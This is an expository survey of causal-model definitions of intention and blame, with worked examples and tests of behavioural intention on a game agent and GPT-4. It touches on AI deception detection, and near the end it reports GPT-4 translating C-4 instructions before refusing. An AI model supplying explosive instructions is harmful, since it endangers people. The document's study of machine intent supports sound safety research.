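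Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included the loop track among their dilemmas, and the removal and guarantee tests can disagree on that case. But with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's equations, the hit is intended under both tests. We therefore can't infer which test people use from their judgments about the loop unless we also know how they imagine the impossible case. The standard trolley problems don't help with chance outcomes either, because everyone in them knows what the lever will do.

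### Intending a particular value

Knowing that a doctor intends to affect whether a patient lives does not tell us which result the doctor is after. For this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a second step. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intends to affect O by doing a.
2. The agent gives some positive probability to a setting in which a leads to O = o.
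3. Among the values of O that a could produce, none has a higher expected utility than o.

Suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer who would otherwise die. The operation has a 70% chance of curing the patient. A cure is worth 10 and the operation itself is worth −1, so operating has an expected value of 6, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the doctor did nothing but the patient's fate were what it would have been with the operation, the expected value would be 7, which is higher than that of operating. So the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives. The operation can lead to a cure or to death, and a cure is better, so the doctor intends to cure the patient.

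The second condition limits the outcomes the doctor can intend to those the doctor thinks possible. The doctor might prefer that the operation make the patient twenty years younger, but gives this no chance of happening, so it is not a candidate. Any probability above zero is enough, however, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves think "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when an action has an uncertain result.

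As written, the third condition sets O to each possible value and takes the average utility, but it does not hold the action at a. In their models a background variable determines which action the agent takes, so the average may include settings in which the agent does something else. This makes no difference if a result has the same value whatever the agent does. Otherwise, it would be safer to hold the action fixed too.

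### Intention, causation and blame

Neither step requires the agent to succeed. If Louis's bomb fails to go off, he still intended both deaths, and if the patient dies during the operation, the doctor still intended a cure. We can also work out what Louis would intend by planting a bomb while he is still deciding whether to plant it, which would be useful to an artificial agent checking its own plans.

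Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a separate, retrospective definition of when an action itself was intended. The agent must actually have performed the action, must have had at least one other option, and must have expected no other option to be better. Requiring another option excludes epileptic seizures. It also excludes an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that his grip fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at the moment he let go, so he did not let go intentionally. They leave it to the modeller to decide whether someone acting with a gun to their head has another option. If refusing and being shot counts as one, the person intended to comply.

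Blameworthiness is calculated differently. An action's blameworthiness for a bad outcome is the probability of the outcome given that action minus its probability given an alternative, or 0 if the result is negative. For example, if an agent does nothing, six people will die. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. Doing nothing therefore has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

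This number falls if the alternative would have cost the agent more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply it by (N − extra cost) / N, where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. If pulling the lever costs 2 more than doing nothing and N is 10, the blameworthiness for the sixth death falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the highest figure. Someone who lets a stranger die therefore deserves little blame if the only way to save him was to die in his place. A larger N gives less weight to such costs, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let its size vary from case to case.

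This formula does not include intention, so by this measure an agent who diverts the ordinary trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death without intending it. However, an agent gets praise for a good outcome only if it intended that outcome.

Conversely, an agent can cause and intend an outcome but have a blameworthiness of 0 for it, as in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's best-known example. Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because Smith survives without it if we hold fixed that Black did not step in. Jones also intended the death, given what he believed. But if we calculate his blameworthiness with probabilities that make Black certain to succeed, Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Jones's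 blameworthiness is 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and point out that nobody could be certain of Black's success. They compare the case to voting for a candidate whom the army plans to install regardless. The conclusion is plausible for the voter but much less so for the poisoner, and it is hard to believe that Jones's guilt depends on how persuasive Black is. The result is easier to accept if blameworthiness is only one part of moral responsibility, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner present it, but they don't say how to combine it with intention.

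### Several agents

Blame is also harder to assign in groups. If enough fishermen overfish, the stock collapses, but each can argue that the others would have overfished anyway, so each may have low blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have prevented the collapse, but leave open how to divide the blame among them. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, divide it using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that credits each member with the average difference they make when they join a group.

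Hammond and colleagues, who published their causal models of games in 2023, adapt the definition of intention to settings where several agents choose policies and each has its own utility. In these settings, it matters whether the other players know that an outcome is guaranteed before they make their choices. Their framework distinguishes interventions that players can take into account when choosing policies from interventions made after the policies are settled.

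Suppose a shop cuts its prices to win a contract worth 10. The cut costs 3, so the shop gains 7. If the shop kept its prices and we guaranteed it the contract, with its rival behaving as before, the shop would gain 10. It therefore intends to win the contract. But if the rival had known from the start that the contract was out of reach, it might have gone after another of the shop's customers and cost the shop 5. The shop would then gain only 5 by keeping its prices, less than 7, so winning the contract would no longer count as intended. The shop was trying to win the contract in either case, so it makes more sense here to hold the rival's policy fixed.

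Halpern returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025), a paper for a conference on artificial intelligence and law. Compagno and Zennaro assume for simplicity that an agent knows the true causal structure, but they cite that paper on the need to consider the agent's own beliefs when a system is complicated or people disagree about how it works.

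## Ward and colleagues: outcomes guaranteed in particular circumstances

To find an agent's intended outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables the agent intends to affect, then pick the best value the action could give those variables. Ward and colleagues object to the second step because the agent may have no influence over whether the best value occurs. Their example is a video recommender that does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. Their definition instead identifies outcomes directly, and says that the agent *intentionally causes* an outcome in particular settings. They give three informal versions of the definition before the formal one.

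### From one outcome to several

The simplest version is the guarantee test for a single outcome. Ward and colleagues apply it to Ashton's example of a robot surgeon that removes brain tumours. The patient is certain to die without surgery and will probably die with it.

Ward and colleagues give no figures, so we will assume that the patient has a one in ten chance of surviving the operation, and that the robot gets 10 if the patient survives and loses 0.5 for operating. Operating then has an expected value of 0.5, and withholding surgery has a value of 0. If the robot withholds surgery and we guarantee the patient's death, it gets 0, which is less than 0.5, so it did not operate in order to kill the patient. If it withholds surgery and we guarantee survival, it gets 10, which is more than 0.5, so it intended the patient to survive.

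This version fails for some agents with several motives, so the next one uses a minimal set of outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does. For example, suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would not donate if she got only one of these benefits. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not care about.

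Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 3 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 4. If Alice keeps her money and we guarantee one benefit, she gets 3, which is less than she gets by donating. If we guarantee any two, she gets 6, which is more. Each pair is therefore a minimal set, as in the earlier job example, and she intends all three benefits. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, so she does not intend to get it.

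Sets of outcomes are needed when an agent has more reason to act than it requires. Ward and colleagues say instead that sets are needed because one reason alone may be too weak to make an agent act, which is not quite right. Suppose the donation costs 7, so that Alice would not donate for one benefit or even for two. The single-outcome version still gives the right answer, because donating has a net value of only 2 and guaranteeing any one benefit is enough to make her keep her money. It fails when the donation costs 5, because she would still donate if one benefit were guaranteed.

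### Guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose someone walks to a shop for milk, and the shop gives every customer a raffle ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a prize worth 100. The milk is worth 3 and the walk is worth −1, so the trip has an expected value of 2.1. Staying at home with a guaranteed win would be worth 100, which is more than the trip, so the versions above imply that the shopper went out to win the raffle.

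This comparison is unfair, because going to the shop did not guarantee a win. We should give the shopper who stays at home the prize only in the settings where the ticket would have won. That adds 0.1, much less than 2.1, so the shopper did not go out for the raffle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already match outcomes to settings in this way, but in every setting at once.

The last informal version requires a minimal set of settings as well as a minimal set of outcomes. The requirement on settings comes from an example in which a spy has infiltrated an enemy navy and wants to send its submarines into a minefield. The spy signals a direction, but in some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine chooses at random. If it happens to choose the minefield, the spy gets the desired result without having intentionally caused it.

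To put this into a causal model, Ward and colleagues define a *contextual intervention*, which is an intervention that takes effect only in chosen settings. It gives a variable two equations:

- In the chosen settings, the variable follows the new equation.
- In all other settings, it follows its ordinary equation.

In the definition of intention, the new equation gives the variable the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy. The variable may now depend on background variables that did not affect it before. For example, if we send the submarine into the minefield in some settings, its course depends directly on where the mines are.

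### The definition, condition by condition

The formal version, Definition 6 in the paper, compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′. Let Y be a set of variables, each with its own set of settings, and let W be the collection of these sets. Then EU(π′; Y ← π in W) is the expected utility of π′ when each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π, but only in that variable's settings.

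An agent following π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables in O, in setting e, if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set Y that includes all of O, with a set of settings for each of its variables, and e belongs to the settings of every variable in O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; Y ← π in W) for at least one π′ in the reference set.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

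The first condition allows an outcome to count as part of a larger set, as Alice's benefits do. It also limits the verdict to settings in which we fix the outcome, and allows the agent to intend different outcomes in different settings. The second excludes an outcome if the agent would still have reason to act when that outcome was guaranteed, as with the destruction of Alice's car. The third excludes by-products, such as the newsletter, and settings that contribute nothing.

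The conditions are easier to apply when Y contains a single variable. Each setting then has a gain, which is how much better the alternative becomes when we fix the outcome in that setting, multiplied by the setting's probability. The second condition requires the gains of the chosen settings to add up to at least EU(π) − EU(π′), the advantage of the agent's policy over the alternative. A minimal set never contains a setting with a gain of zero or less, because removing that setting would leave the total at least as high.

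In this way, the definition separates good results from bad ones without having to identify which value is best. In the earlier example of the doctor, operating had a 70% chance of curing a patient who would otherwise die, and was worth 6. Fixing the patient's fate in the settings where the operation works has a gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is enough. In the settings where it fails, the patient would have died anyway, so the gain is 0. The doctor therefore intentionally causes the cure when the operation works, but does not intentionally cause the death when it fails.

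Since the second condition accepts ties, the definition has the same trouble with equally good options as the longer version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

### Which settings the spy intends

Ward and colleagues give no numbers for the spy's case. Suppose the minefield is equally likely to lie East or West, the spy knows where it is, and the signal arrives with probability 0.8. If the signal doesn't arrive, the submarine goes East or West at random. The spy gets a payoff of 1 if the submarine enters the minefield and 0 otherwise.

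We also need a background variable for the direction the submarine would choose at random, which has a value even when a signal arrives and the submarine doesn't need to choose. The model then has eight settings. The table groups them into pairs because the result doesn't depend on whether the minefield is East or West.

| Signal arrives? | Random choice | Probability | True signal | Silence | False signal |
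|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Minefield | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Safe water | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Minefield | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Safe water | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The true signal is better than silence by 0.4. If the spy says nothing but we fix the submarine's course at what the signal would have made it, the result improves only in the second row, where the signal would have arrived and a random choice would have missed. That row contains two settings, and fixing the course in either one adds 0.2 to the value of silence. Fixing it in both raises that value to 0.9, equal to the true signal's, while fixing it in only one raises it to 0.7. The spy therefore intentionally causes the submarine's course in exactly those two settings.

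This is narrower than Ward and colleagues' conclusion that the spy intentionally causes the submarine to go East in the settings where the minefield is East and the signal doesn't fail. To get their result, we need to compare the true signal with a false one that points to safe water. The true signal's advantage is then 0.8, and fixing the course helps in every setting where the signal would have arrived. Each of these four settings adds a gain of 0.2, so all four are needed to match the advantage.

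Suppose the reference set contains both silence and the false signal. As written, the third condition leaves open whether a smaller choice has to make the same alternative good enough, or whether any alternative will do. The proofs in the paper hold one alternative fixed. On that reading, the spy intentionally causes the course wherever the signal arrives, because the comparison with a false signal is sufficient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead test minimality against the best alternative in the reference set. Under that test, the false signal would make no difference here, since fixing the course in two settings already makes silence good enough.

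Comparing the signal with silence makes the spy's intentions depend on which way the submarine would have gone by chance, because intentionally causing an outcome requires causing it. When the submarine would have found the minefield by itself, the signal achieved no more than silence would have. This dependence may seem strange, since the spy does not know which way the submarine would have gone and sends the same signal for the same reason in either case. If we only want to know the spy's purpose, it is enough that the submarine's course counts as intended in some setting.

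Restricting the settings also makes an example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which uses an informal version of the definition, more precise. One player is strong or weak and can defend or retreat, and the other attacks only if the first retreats. A weak player who defends does so to prevent an attack. If the other player were never going to attack, this player would switch to the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. With contextual interventions, preventing the attack counts as intended only when the player is weak. A strong player would have defended under the honest policy too, so fixing the other player's response in that case gains nothing.

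### Why an intended outcome must also be a caused one

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This rules out freak results the agent could not have foreseen. The agent may still fail in reality. For example, Bob, who has not heard that his insurance has lapsed, intentionally causes a payout in his own model even though he will never receive one.

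The proof shows that the decision meets each requirement in Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. The decision and the outcome both occur in the setting in question. If the alternative policy's decision would have led to the same outcome there, then fixing the outcome in that setting would change nothing, so we could drop the setting and still satisfy the inequality. That contradicts the third condition, so the outcome must have been different. Since the cause is a single decision, it has no unnecessary parts.

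The argument has a gap when the minimal set contains another variable that affects the outcome. Suppose Ann takes a night shift on a hospital ward so that Ben can stay at home. If she did not work, Ben would come in, so the ward will have someone on duty whatever she does. Ben's evening off is worth 5 to her, the shift costs her 2, and an empty ward would be worth −20. Working is therefore worth 3 and not working is worth 0. If Ann does not work, fixing different outcomes gives her the following utilities:

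- With Ben at home, nobody covers the ward, and she gets 5 − 20 = −15.
- With the ward covered, Ben comes in to cover it, and she gets 0.
- With Ben at home and the ward covered, she gets 5.

Only the last is at least 3, so the two outcomes form a minimal set. Ann intentionally causes the ward to be covered, even though it would have been covered without her.

The theorem still holds, because the definition of actual cause allows us to hold other variables at their actual values. If Ben stays at home and Ann does not work, nobody covers the ward, so her working is an actual cause of the ward being covered. The same reasoning applied to Suzy's rock when Billy was ready to throw. In general, if we hold the other fixed variables in place and switch the decision, the outcome must change, because otherwise there would have been no need to fix it.

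However, the paper also draws the corollary that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. Ann's shift is a counterexample. The corollary holds when the outcome forms a minimal set by itself, as in the spy's case, where it correctly excludes the settings in which no signal arrives. In Ann's case, the corollary seems wrong rather than the definition, because she works in order to keep the ward covered without Ben.

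A related theorem shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the model has a path of causal arrows from the agent's decision through the outcome variable to the agent's utility. This is also the graphical condition for an *instrumental control incentive*, which means that an optimal agent would gain or lose by controlling the variable through its decision.

### From affecting a variable to causing an outcome

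Ward and colleagues also state a proposition linking their definition to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. If an agent intends to affect a variable, there should be at least one setting in which it intentionally causes that variable's outcome. For example, if a doctor intends to affect whether a patient lives, there should be a setting in which the doctor intentionally causes the patient to live or die.

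Their proof starts from a minimal set of variables under the 2018 definition. Fixing these variables in every setting makes some alternative good enough. We then remove settings until we cannot remove any more. According to the proof, each variable should keep at least one setting, because otherwise we could have left it out from the start, and the original set would not have been minimal.

This works for a single variable, because if no settings remained, the alternative would be good enough with nothing fixed, which the 2018 definition rules out. But with several variables, the last step can fail. Under the 2018 definition, we know only that we cannot leave a variable out while fixing the others in *every* setting. Fixing them in selected settings may improve the alternative more.

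Suppose a farmer plants a new crop instead of the usual one. In a wet year the new crop's harvest is worth 10 more than the usual harvest, and in a dry year it is worth 6 less. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The new crop also earns a subsidy worth 2 and takes extra work that costs 1. On average the new crop is better by 5 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Suppose the farmer plants the usual crop instead. Guaranteeing the new crop's harvest in every year adds an average of 2, and guaranteeing the subsidy also adds 2. Neither is enough alone, but together they add 4, which is enough, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the farmer intends to affect both the harvest and the subsidy. But if we guarantee the harvest only in wet years, that adds 5, which is enough without the subsidy. The subsidy is then not in any minimal set, so the farmer intends to affect it without intentionally causing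 it in any setting.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer seems better here. If the new crop's harvest were worth 2 more every year, both definitions would count the subsidy as one of the farmer's aims. Making the harvest riskier without changing its average value does not seem like a reason for that to change. Fixing only the good years causes the problem because it gives the farmer the new crop's wet-year harvest and the usual crop's dry-year harvest, a combination that no choice of crop could produce.

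### Ashton's seven requirements

Ashton drew up a list of requirements for a legally useful definition of intent. The first version had twelve, including that the agent must have a choice and must actually do something. Ward and colleagues use a later list of seven:

1. The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely.
3. The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresees and what it takes to cause what.
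4. Intent does not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
6. An agent can obliquely intend side effects.
7. An agent intends the result of a future action only if it is committed to taking that action.

Ward and colleagues claim to meet all of these requirements except the sixth, which they set aside because their definition covers only direct intent. They rely on the theorem about actual causes to meet the requirements on foresight and the agent's own beliefs. They also say that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions meet the requirements less well. This criticism is fair for the requirement that the agent foresee a causal effect, because the 2018 definition can count an outcome as intended when the agent has no influence over it. But like theirs, that definition uses the agent's own beliefs and allows for unlikely outcomes and failed attempts.

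The likelihood requirement is for cases like one Ashton describes, in which an assassin fires from so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but hits anyway. Suppose the chance of a hit is one in a hundred, the death has a utility of 1,000 for the assassin and the shot has a utility of −1, so firing has an expected utility of 9. If the death were guaranteed only in the setting where the bullet would have hit, not firing would have an expected utility of 10, so the assassin intentionally causes the death in that setting.

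If the bullet misses, the assassin does not cause a death, intentionally or otherwise. To make intent independent of success, we have to ask whether the assassin intentionally causes the death in any setting, not just the actual one.

The claim about means is less secure, though it holds for a robot that fetches coffee by getting beans, running the espresso machine and preventing anyone from switching it off. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each step costs 1, so the plan is worth 7. If the robot does nothing, guaranteeing only two steps produces no coffee, while guaranteeing all three gives it 10. The three steps form a minimal set, so the robot intends each one.

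But the definition can fail to count a means as intended when the means works only in combination with the action. The guarantee test missed the hit on the looping trolley track in the same way, when stopping the trolley took both a diversion and a hit. Courts would be unlikely to accept this result. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

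On commitment, Ward and colleagues point out that their definition applies to policies, and choosing a policy commits the agent to its future decisions. But the model has only one decision, the choice of policy. They say this is enough to represent supervised learning and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment), and they leave models with several decisions to future work.

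A single choice of policy cannot represent an agent that reconsiders, as Bob would if he planned the fire on Monday and might lose his nerve by Friday. *Towards Responsible AI* scores how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a goal over time, and counts the agent as committed if the score stays high until the agent believes it has reached the goal or can no longer reach it.

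## Definitions that read intention from behaviour

An observer cannot look up a trained system's utilities and beliefs, but can change its situation and watch what it does. If Bob does not burn his garage when he is certain to get the payout anyway, we can infer, without assigning any utilities, that he was going to burn it for the money.

This idea is older than causal models. In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out two ways to contradict what a person intends. You can tell them that the result won't follow even if they act, which corresponds to the removal test, or that it will follow whether or not they act, which corresponds to the guarantee test. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) builds on Anscombe's work to infer intentions from data, and objects to definitions that begin by assuming a rational agent.

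### Policy oracles

Ward and colleagues represent an agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that takes any intervention on a causal model and gives the policy the agent would follow under it. The model doesn't need to include utilities. In the plain version of Bob's story, part of his oracle looks like this:

| Intervention | Bob's choice |
|---|---|
| None | Burns the garage |
| Payout set to paid | Leaves it alone |
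| Car set to destroyed | Burns the garage |
| Both | Leaves it alone |

An agent *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set of outcomes such that the agent would change its policy if we fixed them all at the values its original policy gives them. This replaces the comparison of utilities in Definition 6 with a visible change of policy. Bob behaviourally intends to get the payout but not to destroy the car. Fixing both changes his choice, but so does fixing the payout alone, so the pair is not minimal. For the rich Bob who hates Alice, the second and third rows would be swapped, so an observer could tell the two Bobs apart even though they light the same fire.

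The definition keeps the contextual interventions of Definition 6, which are hard to carry out. To test an assassin who fires from far away, we would have to guarantee the victim's death only when the bullet would have hit. We could do this in a simulator that replays the same random numbers, but not with a real assassin.

### When behaviour and utilities give the same answer

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention agrees with Definition 6 under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also break ties against its current policy, following that policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

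The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values a policy gives them does not change what that policy is worth. For example, Bob gets 8 by burning the garage whether or not we fix the payout. So if an optimal agent switches to an alternative once the outcomes are fixed, the alternative must then be worth at least as much as the original policy, which is the inequality in Definition 6. Conversely, if the alternative is then worth more, an optimal agent switches to it, and if the two are worth the same, the agent switches because of the assumption about ties.

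Without that assumption, Louis might lose nothing by making the bomb. He would then be indifferent between planting it and not planting it if both deaths were certain anyway. He could plant it regardless, in which case his policy never changes and he does not behaviourally intend the deaths. Definition 6 accepts such ties, so it counts the deaths as intended.

Optimality matters more, because an agent can fail to respond to a guarantee or respond for the wrong reason. A stubborn Bob might light the fire even after the insurer has paid, and we would conclude that he did not intend to get the money. A nervous Bob might call off the fire whenever anything unexpected happens. If he stays home after hearing that Alice's car has already burned, by this definition he intended to destroy it.

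False beliefs can even reverse the result. Suppose Bob's insurance has lapsed and he doesn't know it. Behavioural intention uses the observer's model of the real world, in which Bob's fire brings a payout of zero. We therefore fix the payout at zero and tell Bob, who now sees no point in the fire and stays at home. Because this changes his decision, he counts as having lit the fire in order not to be paid. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since burning an uninsured garage is not optimal.

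The theorem also needs the reference set to include whatever policy the agent switches to, which the proof assumes. An observer cannot choose that policy for the agent. If the observer fixes the submarine's course in the two settings where the spy's signal would have made a difference, silence becomes as good as the true signal, and the spy switches to silence. A comparison with a false signal would have counted more settings, but the spy switches before the observer has fixed them.

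Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition applies to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat would turn the heating off if someone guaranteed that the room would be warm, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room. They say that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intent to it in this way.

### Comparing the world with and without the agent

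An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a value the experimenter picks. In March 2026, Compagno and Zennaro defined an *intentional intervention*, which sets a variable according to the value that one of the variable's effects would have had if the agent had not intervened.

They represent this with a *structural final model*, which pairs two versions of the same system:

1. Start with a causal model of the system without the agent.
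2. Copy all its variables and equations, and give both versions the same background variables.
3. In the copy, replace the equation for the variable the agent controls with a rule, f. This rule depends on the value of the goal variable in the original version.

If the agent controls X and its goal variable is Y, the new equation is X⋆ = f(Y), where the star marks the copy. The original describes what would have happened without the agent. The copy describes what actually happened, so researchers only have data from the copy. An action can depend on its own effects without creating a causal loop, because arrows run only from the original to the copy.

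The main example is a house with a heater. The weather W is 1 if it is warm and 0 if it is cold, the heater H is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and the room temperature is T = W + H. In all four observations, the room is warm and the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold. The model has no arrow between the weather and the heater, so without an agent they should be independent. In the structural final model, they are dependent because the agent turns on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold, and that depends on the weather.

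Compagno and Zennaro simulate this with 10,000 observations. In the version without an agent, coin tosses set the weather and the heater, and a statistical test shows no dependence between them. They then add an agent that turns the heater on if the temperature would have been below 0.5 and off otherwise, and the test shows a dependence.

However, the agent they specify does not heat a house very well. The table shows the four equally likely cases, ignoring negligible noise.

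| Weather | Heater without agent | Temperature without agent | Heater with agent | Temperature with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Cold | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Warm | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Warm | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

In the second row, the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room. The agent sees that the room would be warm, turns the heater off and leaves the room cold. This doesn't affect whether we detect a dependence, since the heater is on in half of the cold cases and none of the warm ones. But to match the original data, we should assume the heater stays off unless somebody turns it on.

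### Was anyone acting at all?

Compagno and Zennaro's method looks in data about a system for signs that an agent has acted on it, whereas Definition 6 and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition both start with a known agent and a known choice. Compagno and Zennaro suggest that their method could help in computer security, for example to find out whether someone is probing a network.

A proof covers the simplest case, in which several independent causes share an effect. If an agent controls one cause and sets it in response to the shared effect, that cause comes to depend on the others. But an agent may be present even when the causes remain independent. An agent that acts at random may only change how often each value occurs, and one that does exactly what the system would have done anyway makes no detectable difference.

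A dependence can also have other explanations. If the house has a thermostat, or a timer that someone set using the weather forecast, the weather and the heater will be related even if nobody is at home. We can infer an agent only if we are confident that the causal model left nothing out. Compagno acknowledges that one could describe a thermostat in the same terms, and that such a model cannot establish by itself that an event is an action, so the researcher has to decide separately whether it is one.

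### Which effect is the agent after?

If we already know that someone is acting, we can intervene on the effects of the action to find out which one matters to them. In Compagno and Zennaro's second example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. Most smokers presumably want only the pleasure, so removing the pleasure should change how much they smoke, but removing the damage should not.

In the simulation, the agent smokes if pleasure would have been above 1 without the intervention. Under its equations, about 60% of people smoke. That share stays the same if we set the damage to zero, but nobody smokes if we set the pleasure to zero. So the method correctly finds that the smoker responds to pleasure.

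However, if we guarantee pleasure by setting it to 2 instead of removing it, everyone smokes, even though they would have the pleasure anyway. The heating agent, by contrast, turns off the heater if the room is certain to be warm, but keeps it on if the room is certain to be cold, even though this no longer helps. The smoker therefore intends pleasure only on the removal test, and the heating agent intends a warm room only on the guarantee test.

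Compagno and Zennaro's method counts both as intentional because it only tests whether the action depends on the effect. This is enough to identify the variable the agent cares about, but to find out which value the agent wants, we also have to look at the rule f. Compagno's earlier fireplace example shows this more clearly. To find out whether people light fires for heat or for light, we can check whether they still light them when the room is already warm, as in summer, and when it is already bright. If they stop in warm rooms but not in bright ones, they want the heat.

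Testing effects one at a time can fail when an agent has several motives. When Alice's donation costs 5, she would still make it if any one of its three benefits were guaranteed or removed, so testing each benefit separately would suggest that she wants none of them. Compagno and Zennaro allow for an agent with several goals, but their formal definition covers only one goal variable. They also note that testing every combination of effects would take too long in large systems.

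### Perfect knowledge, fast action and the case against utilities

Structural final models assume that the agent has *perfect knowledge*, meaning that it knows the true causal structure of the system. They also assume that the agent knows what value the goal variable would have had without the intervention. That is reasonable for someone sitting in a cold room, but less so for a smoker, who would have to know how much pleasure they would have had without smoking.

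Because of this assumption, the method cannot find intentions that rest on causal mistakes. Compagno says that if someone performs magical rites to stay healthy, that intention would not be observable because the rites have no effect. Definition 6 can handle this case if we use the person's own causal model, in which the rites work.

The other assumption is that the agent acts faster than the background variables change. If the weather changes while someone is walking to the heater, the room may be warm by the time they turn it on. Then the two versions of the system would no longer share the same weather, and we would need a model that follows events over time.

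In return, the method can describe agents that do not maximise utility. Compagno and Zennaro argue that people almost never act rationally, so a definition that assumes rationality may miss their actual reasons for acting. Their method could reveal, for example, that someone smokes in order to damage their lungs. The argument is a serious objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which an impatient Bob who burns his garage despite bad odds intends nothing. We can still find out that he wants the money by checking whether he would light the fire if the money were coming anyway.

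They also object to putting the agent inside the causal model, with extra variables for its intentions, decisions or utilities. In their view, this blurs the line between what the system does by itself and what the agent does to it, and creates a loop from the effects of an action back to the action. The point about loops doesn't apply to Ward and colleagues, whose models have none. Utility comes at the end of the graph, with no arrow back to the decision. It affects the choice only because we assume the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

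### Degrees of intention

All these methods classify an outcome as either intended or not intended. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) instead measures the strength of the evidence for intention in a Markov decision process. Its *intention quotient* describes how close a policy comes to the best policy for reaching a chosen goal, using a weighted average over a sequence of states. For example, suppose 0 is the lowest chance of reaching the goal under any policy and 1 is the highest. When Bob burns his garage, he scores 1 both for getting the payout and for destroying Alice's car, so we need to see him in other situations to distinguish the two goals. If he knows that his insurance has lapsed and leaves the garage alone, he scores 0 for destroying the car. He could not have got a payout on this second occasion whatever he did, so we can leave it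 out of the payout average. His average is then 1 for the payout and 0.5 for the car. *Towards Responsible AI* measures the agent's degree of agency alongside its intention quotient, because a high score means little when the agent's choices hardly affect the result.

### Early tests on a game and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied behavioural intention to two kinds of trained system, both now old. The first was an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had found that the agent still ran to the end when they put the coin directly in front of it. Because its policy didn't change, Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end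 when a coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

The paper acknowledges that the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for running to the end. Ruling out the coin completely would have required checking every set of outcomes that includes getting it, which was not feasible.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by telling it in the prompt that an outcome was guaranteed. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical attention.

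In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which suggests that it was not just reacting to the name of any fruit. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first hinted at monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This is weaker evidence of an instrumental goal, because the user said "monkey" in response to a hint, and nobody tested whether GPT-4 would skip the monkey hints if the word was guaranteed in advance.

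A translation request gave a more doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user repeated the request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the definition it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case, it was like Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without knowing that it was his uncle, and the verdict is wrong. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions from the start, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to instruct the user after all.

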